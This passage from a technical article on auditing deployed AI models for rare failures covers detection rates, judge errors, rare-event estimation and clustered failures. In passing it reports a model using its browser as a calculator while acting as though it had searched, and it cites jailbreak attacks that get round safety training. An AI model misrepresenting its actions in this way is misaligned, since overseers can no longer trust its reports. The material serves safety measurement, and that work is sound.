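| Conversations per round | 2,000 | 50 |
| Chance that a conversation fails | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Expected failures | 2 | 1.25 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 80% |
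| Expected failures found | 1 | 1 |
| Measured rate | 8 | 8 |

The histogram treats bins 2 and 7 alike, but bin 2 takes 40 times as long to read. Reviewers also miss one failure per round in bin 2, compared with one every four rounds in bin 7. Training the reviewers might be the best response to bin 2, while bin 7 probably requires a change to the model.

Audit counts can't show which factors are responsible for the measured failure rate. The number of failures found in a bin has a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on the factors only through their product. If the failure chance doubles and the detection probability halves, the distribution stays the same. More audits make the estimate of the product more precise but don't separate the factors.

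The perimeter model of Grant and colleagues has the same problem when both the event rates and the searchers' skill are unknown. They point out that the product of the two is enough for choosing a plan, because the reward counts only detected events. If searchers differ in skill, however, the method must estimate a separate product for each searcher in each cell. Four reviewers and eight bins would require 32 estimates instead of eight.

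The measured failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the probability of detection, so relying on it favours failures that are easy to recognise. A bin with a true rate of 20 and a detection probability of 10% has a measured rate of 2. This is below the audit threshold of 3, so the team would gradually stop reading that bin. It would keep reading a bin with a true rate of only 8 if it detected every failure there.

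Traffic is the easiest factor to separate, because the developer can use its logs to count the inputs at each score without reading the inputs themselves. If the axis is a percentile rank, as in the running example, every bin has the same traffic. The failure chance and the detection probability remain mixed together in the measured rate.

### Real use and red-team attempts

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A red team chooses its own inputs and number of attempts, so its results contain no information about traffic. At the same failure chance, 200 attempts produce on average ten times as many failures as 20, so the natural measure is the success rate per attempt, which estimates p(x) × d(x) for the chosen inputs.

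The measured failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

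Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses highly random. Even without an attack, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that the requests came from had reported 31% for a single try, though it used a different judge of success.

A red team and an audit team can rank the same two problems in opposite orders. Suppose an attack works on half of all attempts but appears in only one conversation in a million, so it causes 0.5 failures per million conversations. An ordinary request that fails once in 10,000 tries but makes up 5% of traffic causes five. The attack is 5,000 times worse per attempt, but the ordinary request causes ten times as many failures in real use.

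Auditors should therefore keep red-team attempts out of the histogram, because they would raise the estimates in the bins where the red team tried hardest. Auditors could instead record the results in a separate Beta distribution for each attack, as in the airline test. Multiplying an attack's success rate by its share of traffic would then give a prediction of failures in real use, but that prediction would go out of date if users started copying the attack.

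### Reading a random fraction of a bin

Suppose a bin's failures follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, and reviewers read each conversation with probability f. The number of failures they read then has a Poisson distribution with mean fm. Statisticians call this thinning. The number of unread failures also has a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 − f)m, and the two counts are independent.

Thinning leaves the histogram's update rule almost unchanged. To estimate the rate in all traffic, the auditors count an audit that covers a fraction f of a bin as f audits. If they also know the detection probability d, they count it as f × d audits. After several audits of a bin of width Δ, the posterior is a Gamma distribution with parameters

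α + H and β + Δ Σ f_s d_s

where H is the number of failures found and the sum runs over the audits. Grant and colleagues use the same correction in a Thompson sampling rule for the perimeter model, adding each search's detection probability to β.

Suppose bin 7 receives 100,000 conversations a week, of which 800 fail. If reviewers read 125 at random each week, they cover 1/800 of the traffic and read one failure on average. Over eight weeks, they complete 1/100 of a full audit of one week's traffic, so eight recognised failures imply about 800 failures a week. The prior and the audit price have to use the same units. If all eight bins have equal traffic, a price of 3 per 1,000 conversations becomes 2,400 for the week's 800,000 conversations.

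If a team reads exactly 125 conversations instead of reading each one with a fixed probability, the number of failures it finds follows a binomial distribution instead of a Poisson distribution. This hardly matters when failures are uncommon. In bin 7, for example, the chance of finding no failures is 36.6% under the binomial and 36.8% under the Poisson.

Random sampling matters much more. Suppose users report 10% of failed conversations and 0.1% of the others. In bin 7 they would report 80 failures and about 99 conversations that had not failed. A reviewer who read 125 of these reports would see about 56 failures. Reading user reports is an excellent way to find failures, but treating them as a random sample would make the estimated failure rate 56 times too high.

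### When a longer search notices less

In Grant and Szechtman's model, a searcher who covers the axis from 0 to y detects each event there independently with probability γ(y), which falls as y grows. If Λ(y) is the expected number of events up to y, the number detected is Poisson with mean Λ(y)γ(y).

In one simulation, the event rate at x is 20 − 20x, and a search of length y detects each event it covers with probability γ(y) = e^(−y). A search of the whole axis covers ten events on average and detects 37% of them, or 3.7. A search that stops at 0.586 covers only 8.3 events on average but detects 56% of them, or 4.6. The shorter search detects 25% more events, even though the model has no penalty for searching further.

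To estimate Λ(y), Grant and Szechtman divide the events detected up to y by the sum of the detection probabilities:

estimate of Λ(y) = Σ Z_i(y) / Σ γ(b_i)

Both sums run over past searches that covered y. Z_i(y) is the number of events detected up to y in search i, and b_i is where that search ended. Suppose two searches ended at 0.5 and three at 1, and together they detected 17 events up to 0.5. The detection probabilities add up to about 2.32, so the estimate is 17/2.32, or about 7.3, which is close to the true value of 7.5. Dividing 17 by the number of searches would give 3.4.

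In their proof that the regret of their upper-confidence rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, the leading terms of the limit are

(5m + 10 λ_max ln T / (m γ_min)) T^(2/3)

where m is the steepest slope that the reward can have and γ_min is the lowest detection probability. Halving γ_min doubles the part of the limit that depends on uncertainty about the rates. As with the sensor theorem, the constants are too large to be useful. For the simulation above, these terms come to about 535,000 events after 50,000 rounds, while a searcher who never detected anything would lose only about 230,000.

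The rule requires the searcher to know γ in advance. If the assumed γ is too high by the same factor everywhere, every estimate of Λ is too low by that factor, but the errors cancel in the product, so the best stopping point stays the same. If the factor varies, the searcher may stop in the wrong place.

### Whether auditors can know their detection probability

When people do the reviewing, part of the drop in detection is predictable. A reviewer who divides a week among more bins reads a predictably smaller fraction of each, while skill at recognising failures may stay the same. This matches a version of Grant and colleagues' perimeter model in which the way detection scales with the number of cells is known but each searcher's basic skill is not. It no longer matches if the reviewer skims to cover the extra bins, because nobody knows in advance how many failures skimming misses.

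Ecologists often repeat a survey to estimate their chance of detecting what is present. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* describes models that use repeated searches of the same sites to separate the chance of detecting a snare from the number of snares present. According to the paper, estimates should be more precise when searchers can identify individual snares. Auditors can easily identify individual conversations because each has its own record.

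Suppose reviewers Ana and Ben independently read the same conversations. Ana finds 12 failures, Ben finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Ana found six of Ben's ten, so she detects about 60% of failures, and her 12 imply a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so they probably missed four.

The calculation works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. If both overlook the same subtle failures, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of their detection probability will be too high. A plausible but wrong drug dose, for example, might escape every reviewer without medical training. *Repeatability of wildlife surveys for estimating abundance* reports a similar limit, since its models could not separate the chance of detecting an animal from the chance that it was available to be seen.

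Methods that use only repeated counts have other weaknesses. *Counting Cats* notes that they assume no false positives, and *Disease‐structured N‐mixture models* cites a result that double-counting fewer than one animal in 20 biases abundance estimates by 21%. Auditors should therefore compare which conversations each reviewer flagged, as well as how many.

Automated review can also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge, a model that evaluates another model's outputs, scored the agent's test conversations, and an automated gate decided whether each one passed. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations with 23 confirmed defects, the gate caught none.

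Much of this came from a fault in the gate, which ignored the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed them all. An audit team that relied on the gate's verdicts would have had a detection probability of zero for these problems, however good the judge was.

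Detection also varied with the kind of defect. Zhang and colleagues rate detection as medium for problems visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, and close to none for some that require reading the whole conversation, such as losing track of which order the customer is confirming. The study was small and covered one company's system, but the same pattern would be a serious problem on an axis of conversation length. If the true failure rate doubled from 4 to 8 while the detection probability fell from 80% to 20%, the measured rate would fall from 3.2 to 1.6.

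### False alarms

An AI judge can also flag conversations with nothing wrong, which the three-factor product leaves out. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected share of flagged outputs as

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a judge that compared reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A judge this accurate would flag about 39 conversations per 1,000 in bin 7, of which seven would be real failures. In bin 1, where the true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, it would flag about 32. The 16-fold difference between the bins' true rates would almost disappear in the flagged rates, and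 both bins would seem well worth auditing at a price of 3.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for these errors by solving the equation for p:

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The team estimates the sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled. This set has to be large when failures are rare, because a single false alarm can change the corrected failure chance substantially. The specificity of 96.8% comes from three false alarms among 94 harmless cases, and it gives bin 7 a corrected failure chance of 0.8%, which matches the true value. Two false alarms would give 2.0%, and four would give a negative number.

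*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator is zero for a gate that never flags anything. The paper also notes that reusing a calibration set for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models.

That assumption may not hold even between bins. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, so the measured failure rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other. The researchers also cite a finding that measured attack success falls as outputs get longer, which they think may reflect judge errors.

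It would be better for people to read everything the judge flags and count only the failures they confirm. To find one real failure in bin 7, they would read five or six flagged conversations instead of 125 chosen at random. The three-factor product would then apply again, as long as the reviewers raised no false alarms of their own. Its detection probability would be the judge's sensitivity times the fraction of flagged failures the reviewers recognise, or about 70% if that fraction is 80%.

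### A spike inside a wide bin

Using a single axis would still cause problems even if detection were perfect. Suppose the failure rate in bin 3 is 0.5 per 1,000 conversations everywhere except in a stretch of width 0.001, where it is 100 per 1,000. This could happen if a classifier gave nearly the same score to every conversation that used a particular template. With 800,000 conversations a week, the stretch would contain 800 of them, and 80 would fail.

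The spike has an area of 100 × 0.001, or 0.1 failures per sweep. Dividing by bin 3's width of one eighth gives 0.8, so the bin's average rate rises from 0.5 to about 1.3. That is still well below the audit price of 3, so auditors who knew every bin's average exactly would never read bin 3.

They lose little by the reward formula, since an audit of the spike alone would yield (100 − 3) × 0.001, or about 0.1 failures per round. But the developer would lose the chance to fix a template that fails one time in ten.

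Narrower bins can reveal the spike. With 32 bins, the average rate in the bin containing the spike is about 3.7, which is high enough to justify an audit. On the cube-root schedule, a team that starts with eight bins would wait more than a year to reach 32.

Splitting only the bins with plenty of data might not help. Grant and Szechtman halve a stretch of the axis once its estimate is precise enough for its length. After 50,000 rounds of one simulated run, the stretches were 1/128 wide around the best stopping point and 1/32 wide at the far end. A bin with a hidden spike would look unpromising and receive few audits, so it would stay wide.

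### Unrelated failures and extra axes

Failures with different causes can have the same score and so fall in the same bin. If bin 7 contains wrong drug doses at a rate of 6 and hacking instructions at a rate of 2, the histogram records only the combined rate of 8. Once the developer fixes the drug doses, the rate drops to 2 and the team stops reading the bin, although the model still gives hacking instructions. Labelling each failure by type would at least show the developer that the bin contained two problems.

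Conversely, an axis can spread one problem too thinly across its bins. Suppose a model fails in one language that makes up an eighth of its traffic, at a rate of 20 per 1,000 conversations. On an axis that groups conversations by language, that language's bin would clearly be worth auditing. On an axis that groups them by risk score, if the language is equally common at every score, the same failures add only 2.5 per 1,000 to each bin's rate. With an auditing threshold of 3 per 1,000, a model with no other failures would never seem worth auditing.

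Adding axes would separate such cases, but each new axis multiplies the number of combinations. With eight bins per axis, three axes make 512 combinations and five make 32,768. Reading 125 conversations from each combination would take 64,000 conversations for three axes and about 4.1 million for five.

The estimates also improve more slowly with more axes. With D axes and K bins on each, the variance after n sweeps is proportional to K^D/n instead of K/n, so the K that best balances bias and variance gives a typical error proportional to n^(−1/(D+2)). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many sweeps with one axis and 100,000 times as many with three.

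*Sensing Cox Processes via Posterior Sampling and Positive Bases* works with more than one dimension. For example, it studies burglaries in San Francisco by repeatedly dividing a map of the city into smaller rectangles. Sharing information between neighbouring places reduces the data needed, but the grids behind its curves still multiply in size with each added dimension. The merging procedure for choosing stretches would not work in more than one dimension, because it depends on the bins lying in a line.

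Another option is to keep a separate histogram for each axis and count every conversation in all of them. Three axes then need only 24 bins, but failures that depend on a combination of axes, such as long conversations in one language with a medium risk score, can be hard to see. If one of the 512 combinations has a failure rate of 100 and traffic is even, it adds only 1.6 to the rate of its bin in each histogram. Histograms for pairs of axes would need 192 bins, and the same combination would add 12.5.

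## When failures are too rare to learn from

The histogram uses the failures reviewers find to direct later reviews. In the running example, reviewers find plenty because bin 7 produces about one failure per 125 conversations. A real model's serious failures can be much rarer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT traffic, using another model as the judge. Disallowed self-harm content appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 27,000. A team reading 1,000 random responses a week would wait about half a year on average to see one.

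### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each conversation fails independently with probability p. The chance that n conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 clean conversations, the limit is about 3 per 1,000, which is the audit price in the running example. By this standard, a team has to read 1,000 conversations from a bin, which takes eight full audits, before it can conclude that the bin isn't worth reading.

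The table assumes a team that reads 1,000 random conversations a week.

| Failure probability | Conversations to expect one failure | Clean conversations to rule it out | Chance of seeing one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 41% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 5% |

At a failure probability of one in a million, the team would need to read for 19 years to expect a single failure, and for 58 years without finding one to rule that probability out. If the team spreads a year's reading evenly over eight bins and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000 for the whole axis but 46 in 100,000 for each bin. If reviewers recognise only 70% of failures, every limit rises to about 4.3/n.

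The histogram's own limits are lower because its prior favours low rates. With the prior from the simulations, the 95% upper limit for a bin after eight blank audits is 1.6 per 1,000 instead of 3. The whole difference comes from the prior, so a team that has to justify its conclusion to outsiders should quote the limit of 3/n.

Noticing a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of an unnoticed type at about 0.4 per 100,000 responses, but they set theirs at 2.9. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. At a rate of 2.9 per 100,000, a type would appear 20 times in the sample on average.

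### When the best plan is to read nothing

If the failure rate is below C everywhere, no audit finds enough to justify it, so the best plan is to audit nothing. Grant and colleagues note in a proof that the optimal action in this case is to do no sensing. Thompson sampling gradually learns to do the same, since each audit that finds no failures makes another audit of that bin less likely.

With eight bins and a price of 3, the team reads two or three bins in the first week. Once every bin has had five audits that found no failures, the plan selects no bins in 79% of weeks. After eight such audits per bin, it selects none in 94% of weeks.

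By the reward formula, this saves the team from wasting time, but the team stops long before it has shown that the model is safe. In the first year it reads each bin about five times, or 5,000 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, wherever it falls on the axis, the team has a 39% chance of finding at least one failure that year. If one in a million fails, the chance is 0.5%.

This could easily happen with a real model. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, including harassment, hate and sexual content. Together they come to at most about 2.7 failures per 1,000 responses, and fewer if some responses fall under more than one kind. At a price of 3, reading at random would not be worthwhile, and the team would depend on its axis to concentrate the failures.

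A team with fixed weekly hours would never stop, because it always reads the bins with the highest draws. It would still have to decide whether to count all failures equally.

### Weighting failures by severity

The team can give each failure a severity weight s, so that finding one is worth s ordinary failures. The reward becomes

r(A) = ∫_A (sλ(x) − C) dx

and a stretch is worth reading when its failure rate is above C/s. If the prior mean moves to this new threshold, the earlier formula for the chance of returning to a bin after n blank audits becomes

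P(χ²₁ > 1 + 2nΔC/s)

With C = 3 and s = 1,000, the threshold is 0.003 failures per 1,000 conversations, or three in a million. The chance of another audit falls to 0.8% only when the bin's exposure, nΔ, reaches 1,000 sweeps, which requires reading a million conversations from that bin. Reaching the same point in all eight bins requires reading eight million.

The team values finding three severe failures as much as the effort of reading a million conversations, so by its own accounting the reading is not wasteful. But it cannot read that many. At 1,000 conversations a week, one bin would take 19 years.

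Until the team finds a failure, the method is little better than choosing bins at random with equal probability. Each bin starts with a 32% chance of being audited in a given week. After a year without a failure, the team has audited each bin about 16 times, and that chance has fallen only to 31%.

Keeping the original prior, with its mean of 3, doesn't help much. Each bin then starts with a 97% chance of an audit, so almost every plan requires more hours than the team has. If the team reads the bins with the highest draws until its time runs out, it tends to choose those it has read least, which spreads its reading evenly. The airline agent was much easier to learn from because 42% of its recorded trials failed.

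With the prior mean at the new threshold, the first failure raises the chance of auditing its bin from about 32% to 80%. If that bin then produces no more failures, the chance returns to 32% only after the team has read about 420,000 conversations there. One conversation misread as a failure could therefore misdirect a team for years, so a second reviewer should confirm any severe failure before it enters the record.

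If failures differ in severity, the team needs a separate histogram for each severity level, because a single histogram would give rude replies and lethal advice the same weight. The team can draw a rate from each histogram, multiply it by that level's weight, and compare the sum with C.

### What a prior can add

Suppose conversations in bin 7 fail once in 10,000 times and those in the other bins fail once in a million. A team that audits 1,000 conversations a week, split evenly across eight bins, would wait about 75 weeks on average for its first failure, which has a 93% chance of being in bin 7. If the team audited only bin 7, the average wait would be ten weeks. Audits can't identify bin 7 soon enough, so that information has to come from the prior.

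A previous model's failure rates are an obvious source. Williams and colleagues tested a more elaborate one, deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. An automated judge counts the failures. Each simulated response continues a real conversation, so a team could place it on the histogram's axis and count the simulated failures in each bin. The method requires the developer's logs and the ability to run the new model, but not access to the model's internals.

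Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would stay the same, and its average score was no better. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, and was more accurate in 8 of them. Outside auditors could use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of private logs, but this raised the typical error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

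The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment.

A forecast like this can mislead auditors for a long time. Suppose a team gives it the weight of 100,000 audited responses in a bin by setting α to 1.7 and β to 100. The team then reads 10,000 responses from the bin and finds four cases, about as many as the real rate would produce. The posterior mean is (1.7 + 4) / (100 + 10), or 0.052 per 1,000, and the real rate is still nearly seven times higher.

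Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that underestimates can lead auditors to miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. Underestimates are worse for Thompson sampling, as Grant's tests of priors suggested, because reviewers then avoid the underestimated bin and gather no evidence to correct the prior.

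### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Several of these methods estimate how often a model would fail if it answered one fixed prompt repeatedly.

Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. Each harmful response in the sample then counts as a thousandth of a failure. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful, together they count as 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful responses among 500.

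In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it writes. They compute these numbers from examples of safe and unsafe text. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, their estimates from 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 unsteered ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

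The method requires the model's weights, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. Its estimates also include the judge's false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when failures are rare.

A team could turn these results into a prior by taking a random sample of conversations from a bin, estimating the failure probability for each and averaging. The main difficulty is that the average may depend on very few conversations. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability of a harmful response from about one in eight million to 28%. If one conversation in 1,000 is that risky and the rest are almost safe, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including none of the risky ones.

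Steering also requires examples of the failure, which a team may not have. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model towards the rare event, using a smooth score that can improve before the event occurs. They limit how far the copy departs from the original during training, because if it produced only the easiest version of a failure, the estimate would usually leave out the other versions and occasionally jump when one appeared.

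The method's largest gain was for events in which particular tokens (words or parts of words) appear in the output. At probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. For the smaller of two models, 128 samples per estimate were then enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But the models were small (at most 2.6 billion parameters), and a token is much easier to recognise than a dangerous plan. In the benchmark by Xun and colleagues, the success of steering depended more on the type of behaviour than on its rarity, so a method that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

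Weighted ensembles leave the model unchanged and redirect sampling while responses are still incomplete. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses at once, pause them at intervals and group similar ones. They copy responses in small groups and drop some from large groups, adjusting the weights so each group's total weight stays the same.

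For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, with a combined weight of 1%. If the team replaces them with 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.002%. If five copies end in a failure and no other response does, the estimate is 5 × 0.002%, or 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary more.

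"Thompson Sampling over Bayesian Histograms for Auditing Deployed AI Models" tests its method on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version grouped responses by the model's internal state at first and by a toxicity score later. It was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000 over 40 runs. The estimates still had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, so a single run was not reliable. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling. Outside auditors can't see the model's internal state and could use only a version like this one, so they might gain nothing from the method.

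The main advantage of weighted ensembles may be that a team can redefine failure after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the responses, which made the event about seven times as common. Two methods whose sampling was tailored to the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best weighted ensembles were within 2%. A developer who revises its safety rules could keep its old samples and judge them again.

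All of these methods produce examples of failures as well as an estimate of how often they happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often a rare event happens from exploring what it looks like. Exploration is useful to auditors even when the estimate is poor, because reviewers who have seen examples of a failure are more likely to recognise it.

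### Estimating risk across many prompts

Auditors need a failure rate for a population of conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates this rate using only prompts and responses. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts to produce a new set in which every response is at least as severe as the mildest one it kept. It again keeps the worst 10%, so each step reaches an event ten times rarer.

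When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000. After 3,700 tests, the estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The method stopped after the first 200 prompts when at least a tenth of them produced the behaviour.

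RARETRAP needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, to identify which harmless responses come closest to failing. Eshra and colleagues tested it only on responses that were too long or too repetitive. Harmful instructions often appear without such near-failures, and a yes-or-no judge would give every harmless response the same score, so the method couldn't use those scores to guide its search.

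RARETRAP can't supply a prior for the histogram because its prompts don't resemble real conversations. It builds them from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a second model, and its estimates depend heavily on which second model is used. The estimated rate of repetitive output from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one second model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in use.

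Extrapolation from the tail keeps the real mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues extend the trend in the ten riskiest test prompts. They assume that −ln p follows a power law in the number of prompts sampled, where p is the highest elicitation probability, or chance of producing the failure, among those prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further tenfold increase in prompts cuts it by another quarter, so the probability for the riskiest prompt would be about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000.

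Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response would contain a particular harmful sentence. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

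The method needs either the model's output probabilities or many responses to each prompt. Sampling many responses works through an ordinary interface but costs more. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt, and 500 when too few prompts had produced a failure.

Extrapolation can also distinguish between bins whose audits found no failures. If the riskiest prompt in bin 7 fails in 1% of repeated tries, and no prompt in bin 2 fails even once in 500 tries, bin 7 should get a higher prior. Jones and colleagues similarly propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to measure how close a model is to failing.

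### Using a forecast without trusting it too much

For a developer with logs, deployment simulation is the best of these sources of a prior, because it uses real conversations and gives a separate count for each bin. Importance sampling could refine that prior where the simulated count is zero, and tail extrapolation could show whether a few dangerous prompts are missing from the sample. Both methods would still need the correct mix of conversations in each bin, because prompts written to provoke failures would make the prior far too high.

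No single Gamma prior can allow well for a forecast that may be 20 times too low. Even the wide shape in the simulations, with α at 0.5, gives only a 0.16% chance to rates more than ten times its mean. The team can instead combine two priors, such as one with 90% of the weight based on the forecast and one with 10% based on the original wide prior. After finding H failures in an exposure of E sweeps, it multiplies each prior's weight by

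[Γ(α + H) / Γ(α)] × β^α / (β + E)^(α + H)

and rescales the two weights to add up to 1. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The expression is proportional to the probability that the prior gave to the observed count.

In the calculator-hacking example, the same four failures in 10,000 responses reduce the forecast's weight from 90% to 5%. The combined posterior mean is 0.42 per 1,000, close to the real rate of 0.35, while the forecast alone gave 0.052. If none of the 10,000 responses had failed, the forecast's weight would have risen to 98%. The only change to Thompson sampling is that each round it first picks one of the two priors at random, according to their current weights, and then draws the bin's rate from that prior's posterior.

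## When failures come in clusters

The four failures that cut the forecast's weight from 90% to 5% were counted as independent events. If one broken web tool had caused all four, a team that counted them as a single event would instead have raised the weight to 95%.

Failures come in clusters when one cause produces many of them. The cause might be a bug in an update, a template that many customers share, or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that spreads through a forum. Such failures are dependent, so finding one is a reason to expect more like it.

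### Twelve failures from one cause

Suppose the auditors have sampled bins 2 and 7 twelve times each, and every sample was a failure. The failures in bin 7 had twelve unrelated causes and occurred in eight different weeks. The failures in bin 2 all occurred in one week and came from users who had copied the same prompt.

The histogram records twelve failures and an exposure of 1.5 sweeps for each bin, so both have the same posterior, with a mean of 7.5 failures per sweep and a 95% range of 3.9 to 12.2. That is reasonable for bin 7. But the auditors have seen only one cause in bin 2. Applied to causes, the same formula gives a 95% range of 0.06 to 2.8 new causes per sweep for bin 2. The auditors also know very little about how many failures the next cause would produce.

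A simple check is to divide the variance of the weekly counts by their mean. For a Poisson count this ratio is 1, and statisticians call a higher ratio overdispersion. If bin 7's weekly counts are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is 0.9. For bin 2, with one count of twelve and eleven zeros, the ratio is 12. With twelve audits, independent failures would produce a ratio above 1.8 only about 5% of the time.

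A ratio of F multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by F and its standard deviation by √F. By this measure, bin 2's posterior is about 3.5 times too narrow.

Clusters matter less when reviewers read only a small random sample of the traffic. If failure counts in the full traffic have a variance-to-mean ratio of F, and reviewers read a fraction f of the conversations, the ratio in their counts is 1 + f(F − 1). If they read 125 of a bin's 100,000 weekly conversations, a ratio of 25 in the traffic becomes 1.03 in the sample. A single cause would have to produce about 9,600 failures in a week to put twelve in that sample. Overdispersion is therefore mainly a problem when a team reads most of a small system's traffic or when a burst is very large.

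### Failures that trigger more failures

The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, is a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. Researchers have used it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, among other things. For one bin, the failure rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + a Σ (1/τ) e^(−(t − t_i)/τ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier failures, which occurred at times t_i. Each failure directly triggers *a* others on average, after an average delay of τ, the memory time. If *a* is zero, the model reduces to a Poisson process.

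*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) gives an equivalent description, from a 1974 result by Hawkes and Oakes. Background failures arrive independently, and each starts a cluster that includes itself and every failure it triggers, directly or indirectly. When a is below 1, the average cluster size is 1 + a + a² + …, or 1/(1 − a). At a = 0.8 the average is five failures, so a bin with a long-run rate of 8 would have a background rate of 1.6.

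Over a long period t, the count has mean μt/(1 − a) and variance μt/(1 − a)³ (*Hawkes Processes*, 2015). The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1/(1 − a)², which is 25 at a = 0.8. At that value, the histogram's posterior is about five times too narrow for a team that reads everything in the bin, and twelve failures carry about as much information on the long-run rate as half an independent failure.

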